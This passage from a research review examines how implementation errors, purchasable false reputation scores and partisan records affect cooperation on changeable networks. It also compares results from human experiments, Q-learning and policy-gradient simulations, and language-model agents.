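Errors in this game make cooperation less rewarding but leave all the comparisons between payoffs intact, so the smaller reward may not by itself explain a fall in cooperation. Suppose two linked players both mean to cooperate. Both actions come out as intended 72.25% of the time, and each player earns 3. Both are reversed 2.25% of the time, and each earns −3. In the remaining cases one action is reversed, and each player is equally likely to earn 5 or −5. Each player therefore averages 2.1 points, which is 70% of the 3 they would earn without errors.

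The other three payoffs shrink in the same proportion, to 3.5, −2.1 and −3.5, and having no link still pays zero. A player who cared about average earnings and knew what everyone intended would therefore have the same reasons to cooperate, cut links and form links as in the game without errors.

If players had kept the same intentions and links, the errors alone would have cut a group's points per round by 30%, from 56 to about 39 in the slow groups and from 96 to about 67 in the fast ones. The actual totals were −20 and 21, so most of the loss came from how players responded to the errors.

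An experiment with two-person games supports the same conclusion. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, reversed one action in eight but told some players what their partner had intended. Those players cooperated as much as players in games without errors, and more than two thirds of them followed strategies that ignored the actual outcome. Errors did little harm, at least in pairs, once players could tell them from deliberate defections.

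### How much five actions reveal

The table compares a player who always means to cooperate with one who always means to defect. It shows how often each would display a given record when the computer reverses 15% of actions.

| Cooperative actions among the last five | Always means to cooperate | Always means to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 or 3 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 83.5% |

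A completely well-meaning player has two or more defections on record about 16% of the time. Someone with seven such neighbours would see at least one record this bad in about 72% of rounds, so a player who dropped everyone with two recorded defections would soon lose good partners.

A record in the middle row is equally likely to come from either player, while one in the bottom row is about 375 times as likely to come from the defector. Real players are less consistent than these two, and some people with bad records had probably been retaliating. Still, errors give a player good reason to tolerate a mixed record, but much less to tolerate a very bad one.

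### Leniency and forgiveness in link decisions

Gallo and colleagues call players lenient when they keep a link they could have cut to someone who has cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and forgiving when they propose a link to such a person. In the fast groups, errors made players more lenient and more forgiving. The odds of cutting a link to someone with a very bad record were about 61% lower than in groups without errors, and the odds of proposing one were about twice as high.

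The changes were nearly the same for people with mixed records, although a mixed record is much easier to explain by bad luck. Players seem to have given more people the benefit of the doubt than the errors justified. They hardly ever cut links to people who had cooperated in at least four of five rounds, with or without errors.

None of these effects was significant in the slow groups. Gallo and colleagues attribute this to the longer wait between chances to change a link. On average, a given pair got a chance once every eleven rounds in the slow groups and every second round in the fast ones. With errors, a cooperator loses an average of 3.5 points per round to a persistent defector, so a cooperator who missed a chance to cut the link would lose nearly 40 points in a slow group and about 7 in a fast one.

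The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for a difference between the speeds is indirect. The estimates for leniency in the slow groups point in the same direction as those in the fast groups but rest on far fewer decisions, and Gallo and colleagues analysed the two speeds separately instead of testing whether the effects differed. A separate comparison supports their account better. The odds that a player cut a link to someone with a very bad record were lower in the fast groups than in the slow ones, by about 64% among groups without errors and about 75% among groups with errors, so players tolerated more when they would soon have another chance to leave.

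This may be one reason speed made so little difference in this experiment. The fast groups had 5.5 times as many opportunities to change links, but their members were less likely to drop a defector at each one.

In the fast groups, players were also more willing to cut links they had accepted than links they had proposed. When the neighbour had a mixed record, the odds of cutting were about 50% higher for an accepted link.

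### Weaker retaliation and hidden defections

Players were also less inclined to answer defection with defection when there were errors. In the fast groups without errors, a cooperator's odds of defecting in the next round were about six times as high when half of their neighbours had defected as when none had. With errors, they were less than three times as high. In the slow groups, they were about ten times as high without errors and about five times as high with them.

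Reacting less strongly to defections makes sense when some are accidents. If a player has seven neighbours who all mean to cooperate, at least one will appear to defect in 68% of rounds. But weaker retaliation also reduces the penalty for deliberate defection. In the fast groups, errors more than doubled the odds that a cooperator would defect even when every neighbour had just cooperated.

Gallo and colleagues found that players in the fast groups relied less on retaliation than those in the slow groups, with or without errors, although the difference was only marginally significant without them. They conclude that people replace action punishment with network punishment when they can change links often. Under the single-action rule, network punishment spares neighbours who have done nothing wrong.

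The last mechanism is what Gallo and colleagues call opportunistic play, in which a player with a good record defects because others may take the defection for an accident. Players who had cooperated in at least four of the last five rounds chose to defect 16% of the time in the fast groups without errors and 30% of the time in those with errors. In the slow groups, the rates were 14% and 33%.

These figures probably overstate how often people hid behind the errors. Without errors, everyone with such a record had chosen to cooperate at least four times, but with errors, some had chosen to cooperate less often and been lucky, so the group with good records included more people inclined to defect. Others in the group may have defected because a neighbour appeared to have defected. The increase is large enough that deliberate hiding plausibly explains some of it, but the data do not show how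 much.

### Cooperators who cannot find each other

If cooperators keep links to defectors and offer them new ones, assortment should suffer. Gallo and colleagues measured it among players who had chosen to cooperate in the first round, before anyone could react to anyone else. Let H be the share of these players' links that go to one another, and w their share of the group. The index is

(H − w)/(1 − w).

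Errors reduced it significantly in the fast groups, from 0.122 to −0.006. In the slow groups, the drop from 0.061 to −0.024 was not significant.

In a group of 12, an index near zero still indicates some assortment. Players cannot link to themselves, so an initial cooperator has slightly fewer fellow cooperators to link to than w implies. If everyone is linked to everyone else, no sorting has taken place, and the index is −1/11, or about −0.09. Measured from that baseline, errors cut assortment in the fast groups by more than half, from about 0.21 to 0.085, though cooperators still linked to one another somewhat more often than chance would produce.

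Because errors changed link decisions, retaliation and the temptation to defect together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the loss of cooperation. The experiment also tested only one, fairly high error rate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) varied the rate in two-person games that neither player could leave. When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, as it was for Gallo and colleagues, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one action in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Rare errors may also do little harm in networks where players can change their links.

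Fudenberg and colleagues also found that in games where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies overlooked a partner's first defection. (A later replication succeeded, according to FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.) In a pair, overlooking an accidental defection saves a player's only relationship. On a network where players can change partners, however, keeping a doubtful partner may mean giving up a better one, and it leaves the doubtful partner in contact with cooperators.

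### Buying a better record

Random errors can make any player look better or worse, but in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), records were wrong only when players deliberately changed them. In Lausanne, 140 students played in seven groups of 20, with payoffs of T = 10, R = 7, P = 0 and S = 0. Each player had a score from 0 to 5, the number of times they had cooperated in the last five rounds. In each round, a player could drop one neighbour and offer a link to one randomly drawn stranger, who could refuse.

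In three groups, the scores were always true. In the other four, players could spend 4 points per unit to raise their displayed score after choosing their action and before anyone changed links. The increase lasted one round. Everyone knew others could do this, but nobody could tell whether a particular score was true.

Average cooperation hardly differed between the two conditions, starting at around 60% and ending at around 50% in both. Players' true scores at the end did not differ significantly. Displayed scores were higher than true ones, and players accepted fewer new links when scores could be false.

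About 60% of the players bought less than half a unit per round on average, and Antonioni and colleagues call them reliable. The rest, whom they call cheaters, mostly bought between half a unit and two units per round. Cheaters cooperated much less than reliable players, but the two groups' displayed scores were not significantly different. Cheaters with a true score of 0 or 1 typically paid to show about 3, which was enough to avoid losing links, and hardly ever paid to show a perfect score.

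Cheaters finished with more points than reliable players, even after paying for their scores. They earned about as much as the average player in the groups with true scores, so the possibility of cheating mainly made reliable players poorer. Inequality also rose. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.271 with true scores and 0.370 with false ones.

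Whether buying scores caused the cheaters' success is less clear, because players chose whether to cheat, and those who did also defected more often, which earns more in any single round. Antonioni and colleagues do not report a fairer comparison, with players who defected equally often but could not disguise it. The finding that cooperation held up is also uncertain, because seven groups may be too few to detect a moderate decline.

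### When a false score is cheaper than a real one

The payoffs show why cheating was attractive. To raise their true score by one, a player has to cooperate once more in five rounds. This costs T − R = 3 points for each neighbour who cooperates in that round, and nothing for the others, because P and S are equal. The higher score then lasts for five rounds. With k cooperating neighbours, an honest unit therefore costs 3k/5 points per round, and a bought one costs 4. Buying is cheaper when

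k > 20/3,

or from seven cooperating neighbours upwards.

At the start, when each player had four neighbours, earning a good score honestly cost less than buying a false one. But the networks in this experiment grew dense. A player linked to all 19 others, half of whom cooperate, has nine or ten cooperating neighbours, and for that player a unit of score costs more to earn than to buy. The single-action rule causes this, because a player who cooperates must do so with every neighbour at once, while the price of a false score stays the same.

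In a trial session, Antonioni and colleagues had set the price at 9 points and found that very few players paid it. At that price, buying is cheaper only for a player with more than 15 cooperating neighbours, and players would seldom have had that many.

To test whether the pattern would persist in larger groups, the same team simulated up to 1,000 players for 100 rounds, with rules and numbers chosen to match the experiment (Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues, 2018, *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*). Half of the players were cheaters, who defected outright 30% of the time. When a cheater's score was below their neighbours' average, they always bought enough points to reach it. Other players in that position did so a quarter of the time. Apart from the cheaters' outright defections, all players cooperated with a probability slightly below their neighbours'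 average cooperation rate.

In the simulations, large groups behaved like small ones, with less fluctuation from round to round. This supports using small groups in the laboratory only if people in a large group would follow the same rules, and they may not. Lozano and colleagues report that the simulated networks became very dense. A player with 250 cooperating neighbours would give up 750 points to cooperate once, but could get the same improvement in its score by giving up 20 points to falsify it. Real players would probably notice this, but the simulated ones could not, because their rules ignored earnings and the number of cheaters was fixed. The simulation therefore cannot show whether honest players would start to cheat once they saw that cheaters did better.

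### Unequal earnings and fair earnings

In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, Tsvetkova (2021) asks separately how widely earnings are spread and whether people who cooperate more also earn more, because a rise in the Gini coefficient does not show who has become richer. Records could widen the spread by helping cooperators exclude defectors, and most people would find that less objectionable than a spread that favours cheats.

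Tsvetkova reanalysed data from nine experiments in which the records were accurate. Where players could choose their partners, records had no consistent effect on the spread of earnings. The spread was wider with a record in 10 of 23 comparisons and narrower or unchanged in the others. Only the experiment by Cuesta and colleagues showed a significant increase. Without a record, players in that experiment could not identify defecting neighbours.

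Accurate records tended to make cooperation more rewarding. The link between cooperating and earning was stronger with a record in 12 of 15 comparisons, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.018). But Tsvetkova finds this only after leaving out eight comparisons from the 2018 experiment by Melamed and colleagues. Leaving them out is defensible because nearly everyone cooperated in those games, so there was little variation in behaviour to relate to earnings. The test also treats the comparisons as independent, although several share the same groups without a record, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

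In the groups with false scores, by contrast, earnings became more unequal, and the players who cooperated less earned more. Average cooperation was almost the same in both conditions, so comparing it alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Why errors and false scores had different effects

Cooperation fell with random errors but held up with bought scores, even though bought scores hid more about players' behavior. The amount of misinformation therefore does not explain the difference. With 15% errors, a player who always means to cooperate shows an average of 4.25 cooperative actions out of five and one who always means to defect shows 0.75, so the two remain easy to tell apart on average. Bought scores made cheaters look almost the same as honest players.

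The direction of the mistakes is a better explanation. Errors make some cooperators look like defectors, but bought scores never do. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, a modelling paper, points to the same distinction, because others may exclude a cooperator whom they mistake for a cheat. When false accusations are possible, cooperating is a less reliable way to keep partners. With a 15% error rate, intending to cooperate raises the chance of a good mark from 15% to 85%, a gain of 70 percentage points instead of the 100 it would be without errors. With bought scores, cooperating always added exactly one unit to the score. Even cheaters could save up to 20 points over the next five rounds by cooperating once.

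Besides making the record wrong, the errors turned intended cooperation into actual defection, which reduced neighbours' points and could provoke them to defect in return, whereas a bought score did not change anyone's action. The players in Lausanne were also not told what each neighbour had just done, so they had less to retaliate against.

Payoffs probably mattered too. In the game of Gallo and colleagues, a cooperator who misjudged a partner lost 5 points per round. In the game of Antonioni and colleagues, the same mistake left the cooperator no worse off than having no link, so a false score could do little to discourage cooperation. Even true scores in that game were vague, because they left out the order of actions and players could not recognise a neighbour from one round to the next. Cooperation was also only moderate when nobody could falsify a score, so there was less of it for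 false scores to reduce.

Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, it isn't possible to tell which difference led to the different results. The contrast is also less certain than it looks, because the finding of lower cooperation comes from 32 groups and the finding of no change comes from seven. Experimenters could separate the explanations by using the same payoffs in every group and changing only the displayed record, so that it makes cooperators look worse in some groups and defectors look better in others.

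### True records that mislead

A record can also mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose half of a person's partners support their political party and half support the opposing one. If this person gives 50 units to each partner from their own party and 10 to each of the others, their average is 30, the same as that of someone who gives 30 to everybody. A possible partner from either party learns little from this average about how the person would treat them.

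Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023), in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*, tested what happens when records differ in this respect. They placed 1,073 Americans in 40 groups, where players decided separately how many of 50 units to give each partner, who received double that amount. Players could replace one partner every four rounds. All records were accurate and covered the last three rounds.

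| What players saw | Cooperation in the first eight rounds | Separation by party at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One overall average, parties hidden | Among the highest | Low |
| One overall average, parties visible | Intermediate | Higher |
| Only the average towards the person's own party, parties visible | Lowest | Higher |
| Separate averages for each party, parties visible | Among the highest | Not significantly different from when parties were hidden |

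Cooperation ended high in every condition. As with bought scores, the quality of the record affected how people fared with one another more than it affected the final level of cooperation. When players saw one overall average and everyone's party, a possible partner from the other party needed an average about 18 units higher to be as likely to receive a proposal as one from the proposer's own party. When the average covered only a person's own party, the required difference was 23 units, nearly half the maximum anyone could give.

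When players saw separate averages, they still preferred their own party, but less strongly, and they no longer dropped partners because of party. They also cooperated more from the first round, before there was any behaviour to learn from. Simpson and colleagues infer that people expected generosity towards the other party to help their reputation. Members of a party might instead have shunned anyone known to be generous to opponents.

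The computer calculated these averages, so nobody's opinion could affect them. Outside the laboratory, people who judge the same act more harshly when an opponent commits it would pass on records that are systematically biased against opponents. Simpson and colleagues leave that case to future experiments. If this bias, like random error, makes cooperators look like defectors, it may do more damage than the inflated scores that players bought in Lausanne.

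## Simulations with learning agents and language models

Human experiments can test only a few combinations of records, payoffs and linking rules, because each combination needs many groups of paid participants. Simulations can test far more, and can change one feature at a time. In most of the models described so far, players copied others or followed rules that the researchers wrote, often including a rule to leave defectors. Newer simulations let agents work out for themselves how to act and which partners to keep.

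Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more. In Q-learning, a common form, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth in each situation it can distinguish. After every action it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

The number α sets how fast estimates change, and γ sets how much weight future payoffs get. An agent can therefore learn that defecting is a bad choice if defecting tends to lead to worse situations, even though it gives a higher immediate payoff.

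### Learning which links to cut

Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents with four neighbours on average. The agents used Q-learning to decide whether to cooperate or defect and whether to keep or cut links. They chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour, and observed only whether neither, one or both of the pair had cooperated in the last round. The reward for cooperating or defecting was that round's payoff from the neighbour. The reward for keeping or cutting a link was the total payoff from the neighbour between one chance to change links and the next.

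An agent could consider cutting a link only if it had cooperated and the neighbour had defected. Agents therefore learned whether to leave defectors, but the rules already prevented them from leaving cooperators.

When agents could change links every round, cooperation was above 90% for most payoffs with T up to about 1.18 times R. When they could change links only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply in the harsher games. At every 10,000 rounds, it partly recovered in the milder games. Even the harsher games were mild compared with those in human experiments. In a donation game, T = 1.18R means a benefit about 6.6 times the cost, and the 50-and-100 game is far outside the range Weng and Lee tested.

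In the baseline network, agents cut links at random, so comparisons with it measure the value of choosing which links to cut, not the value of being able to change links at all. With T = 1.18R and random replacement partners, learning agents kept cooperation high at most update rates, but it dipped when they had one chance to change links every 100 rounds. When they could look for replacements who had mostly cooperated, cooperation stayed above 80% at every rate. Access to strangers' records seems to have helped most at the intermediate rate of one chance every 100 rounds.

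### A comparison with fixed links

*Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) comes closer to comparing fixed and changeable networks. Its 100 agents all started linked to one another and played with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1. At each step, the computer drew a pair either to play or to reconsider their link. Either agent could cut a link, and both had to agree to a new one.

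| Link decisions per game played | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|
| None | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | About 40% |
| 0.2 or more | 100% |

Agents first learned to defect, then to cut links to defectors, and later to reciprocate cooperation. Fan and colleagues argue that cutting links is easier to learn because it quickly stops a loss, and that it protects cooperators until they discover that reciprocating increases their payoff.

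The comparison disadvantages the fixed network, where every agent kept all 99 neighbours. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents on 300 fixed networks and found that mutual defection took over on most dense networks but was less common on sparse ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the high cooperation at the slowest update rate in the table to agents ending up with few links, so an equally sparse fixed network might have produced some of the same cooperation. Even at that rate, one link decision per episode, each of the 4,950 pairs came up about 40 times in 200,000 episodes, far more often than in the slow groups of any human experiment.

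### What agents know about strangers

In the simulations by Fan and colleagues, agents knew nothing about a stranger when they decided whether to link. Once linked, they saw the new neighbour's latest action, whoever it had been directed at, before they first played. A defector therefore could not count on a new partner being unaware of what it had just done, so the simulations may not show that strangers' records are unnecessary.

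In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), all agents could see each other's recent actions. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) removed this information in a later version of the game. Each of its 30 agents chose a partner every round, and the partner could not refuse.

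| What agents could learn from | Games with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own games only; only the agent who chose learns about choosing partners | Below 20% |
| Own games only; both agents learn about choosing partners | Above 40% |
| As above, with one random observer at each game | Over 90% |

With one observer per game, an agent watched one game per round on average, a small share of the games a global record would show. In groups of 50, mutual cooperation dropped to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%. These results support the view that knowing only one's own partners is not enough, but the ban on refusing partners probably makes strangers' records more valuable. A cooperator cannot turn away an unknown defector that chooses it, so it needs to recognise the defector to retaliate.

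Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, found another way for agents to cooperate without such records. Their 20 agents played in pairs, with payoffs T, R, P and S of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and either partner could leave after each round for a random new one. In the earlier *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents could see a new partner's last action. In the 2026 study, they had no information about a new partner, but they could treat the first round with that partner differently from later ones.

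Most agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay anyway, and cooperate from the second round on. They often left partners who defected after the first round. Cooperation reached about 75%, whereas agents matched at random learned to defect. Without being programmed to, the agents had learned the trust-building phase that theorists derive for partners who don't know each other's history.

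In theory, one round of trust-building is not quite enough to deter defection in this game. Defecting on an established partner gains T − R = 2 points immediately, while repeating the trust-building phase loses R − P = 2 points in the next round, which may never happen. Russell and colleagues suggest that agents who left a partner lost more than this because some of the agents available for a new partnership were persistent defectors. If every pair had defected once and then cooperated for the rest of a 20-round episode, 95% of rounds would have been cooperative. The actual share was lower, partly because about a quarter of agents still changed partners after each round. Giving agents a third stage, with its own behaviour, lowered mutual cooperation to about 60%.

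More information can also reduce cooperation. When agents in the experiment by Son and colleagues chose partners and saw one past action, mutual cooperation fell to below 30% if they also saw each opponent's identity. Defectors could then pick out agents who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. Adding identities had no significant effect when agents saw five or ten actions. Without identities, the number of visible actions (one, five or ten) made no significant difference. Similarly, Cuesta and colleagues found that people cooperated about equally with records of three and five actions.

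### Why partners must differ

Russell and colleagues studied agents that learn by policy gradients, a method in which an agent directly adjusts its probability of cooperating, and worked out mathematically when this learning leads towards cooperation. The researchers impose a rule for leaving partners, called out-for-tat, instead of having the agents learn whom to leave. Under this rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated.

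Suppose an episode lasts two rounds, cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and agents' probabilities of cooperating have mean μ and variance V. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that cooperates keeps a partner who also cooperated, and such partners tend to be more cooperative than average. Taking all cases together, its next partner cooperates with probability μ + V. First-round cooperation therefore brings in an extra bV, while the agent pays c for cooperating in either round. Average learning moves towards cooperation if

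bV > 2c.

If all agents are alike, V is zero and keeping a partner has no benefit, because any replacement would be just as good. V is at most 1/4, when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so the condition requires b > 8c. (The paper's text gives b > 4c, which does not follow from its formula.) Longer episodes relax the requirement. Over two rounds, the opposite rule, keeping only defecting pairs together, works equally well because it traps defectors with each other.

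Russell and colleagues also prove that always staying with a partner leads to defection on average. Their agents are not a fair model of people on a fixed network, because they cannot respond to what a partner has done and so cannot retaliate.

Chance can produce the variety that the condition requires. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, V must be above 0.067, but in one simulation that started with V at 0.05, a cluster of cooperators still formed alongside a cluster of defectors. Even agents who all started with a 50% chance of cooperating could split in this way if they learned quickly, because their different experiences led them to behave differently.

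### Language models on a changeable network

Language models can play the same game if researchers describe each round in words. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) put eight language-model agents on a changeable network for 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1.00. In each round, it cooperated either with all its neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or with none. After each round, agents decided whether to drop a randomly drawn neighbour or add a randomly drawn stranger, based on the other agent's last action.

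The table shows the share of cooperative choices when all eight agents used the same model.

| Model | Small-world start | Start with a few hubs | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Phi3 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemma3 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network with allowing broader interaction, but the number of neighbours may be a better explanation. In their games with mixed models, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network and 2.5 on the random one. A lone cooperator with 6.25 neighbours pays 31 cents per round and can afford only three rounds before the rules force it to defect. With 2.5 neighbours, it can afford eight.

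Cooperation also varied with the wording of the instructions, averaging 65% under neutral instructions, 89% when agents were told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when they were told to maximise society's. The selfish instruction may have raised cooperation because the models predicted that cooperating would attract partners, but the study cannot distinguish this from a simple reaction to the words. The neutral instructions also told agents to take neighbours' previous choices into account, so any conditional cooperation may come partly from the prompt.

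Every group could change its links, so the study does not test whether link changes cause cooperation. Mistral might have cooperated just as fully on a fixed network. The models were also small and freely available, and larger models may behave differently. As of December 2026, no language-model study appears to have compared fixed and changeable links with everything else equal.

Such a study would have to control the instructions carefully. In *NetworkGames* (2025), which used fixed networks, cooperation rose from 28% to 67% when different personalities were assigned to the best-connected agents, who made up fewer than 10% of the total. This was a larger increase than changeable links produced in the human experiments with targeted choice. Models may also use records differently from people. In the reputation tests in *CoopEval* (2026), they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated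 in the last round than with agents that had no history.

### Similar averages, different decisions

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language models directly with people by repeating the large 2012 experiment on a lattice and an uneven network, with the same payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0. They tried nine open models on the lattice, then used a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

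| Network | People: average | Model: average | People: spread | Model: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

All four of the model's averages are within 10 percentage points of the human ones, and its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. But on the uneven network, people cooperated about 8 points more when links were fixed than when the computer reshuffled them, while the model cooperated about 5 points less. A researcher who used the model in place of people would therefore have got the direction of this effect wrong. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the simulated trajectories were noisy.

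Groups with the same average cooperation rate can also differ in ways that matter once players can change partners. On a fixed network, everyone in one group might cooperate at random 37% of the time, while in another group 37% of players always cooperate and the rest never do. If links could change, players in the second group could identify good partners from a single action, but players in the first would gain nothing by replacing a defector. On the fixed lattice, the variance between people was about six times the variance between the model's agents. By the bV formula, a model that matched people's average cooperation there could still greatly understate the value of choosing partners.

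The model's agents also responded to their neighbours' previous actions differently from people. Replacing 20% of the agents with ones that acted at random brought fluctuations in cooperation on the fixed networks closer to the human data, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the decision rules still differed from people's.

### What simulations can add to the human evidence

People who cooperate on a network whose links they can change may be generous or may have brought habits from outside the laboratory. Learning agents that start with no preference for cooperation and pursue only their own payoffs have neither generosity nor such habits, so their cooperation shows that self-interest and partner choice can be enough under the simulation's rules. People may still cooperate for other reasons. Many cooperate in their first game, whereas the agents in the simulation by Fan and colleagues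 had each played about 600,000 games by the time more than 80% of them were cooperating.

Simulations can also help researchers choose which human experiments to run. Leung and colleagues found that agents who used a global record only 30% of the time reached about 85% mutual cooperation. Experimenters could test this in people by keeping the payoffs and linking rules constant and varying the share of strangers whose last action players see. Gallo and Yan compared records of neighbours with records of everyone but tested nothing in between, so their results do not show how much a partial record would help.

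Researchers could also use learning agents to test whether honest players would start to cheat, which Lozano and colleagues left open in their simulation of falsified scores. Agents that learn from their earnings could discover that cheating increases them, and researchers could then see whether cooperation survives.
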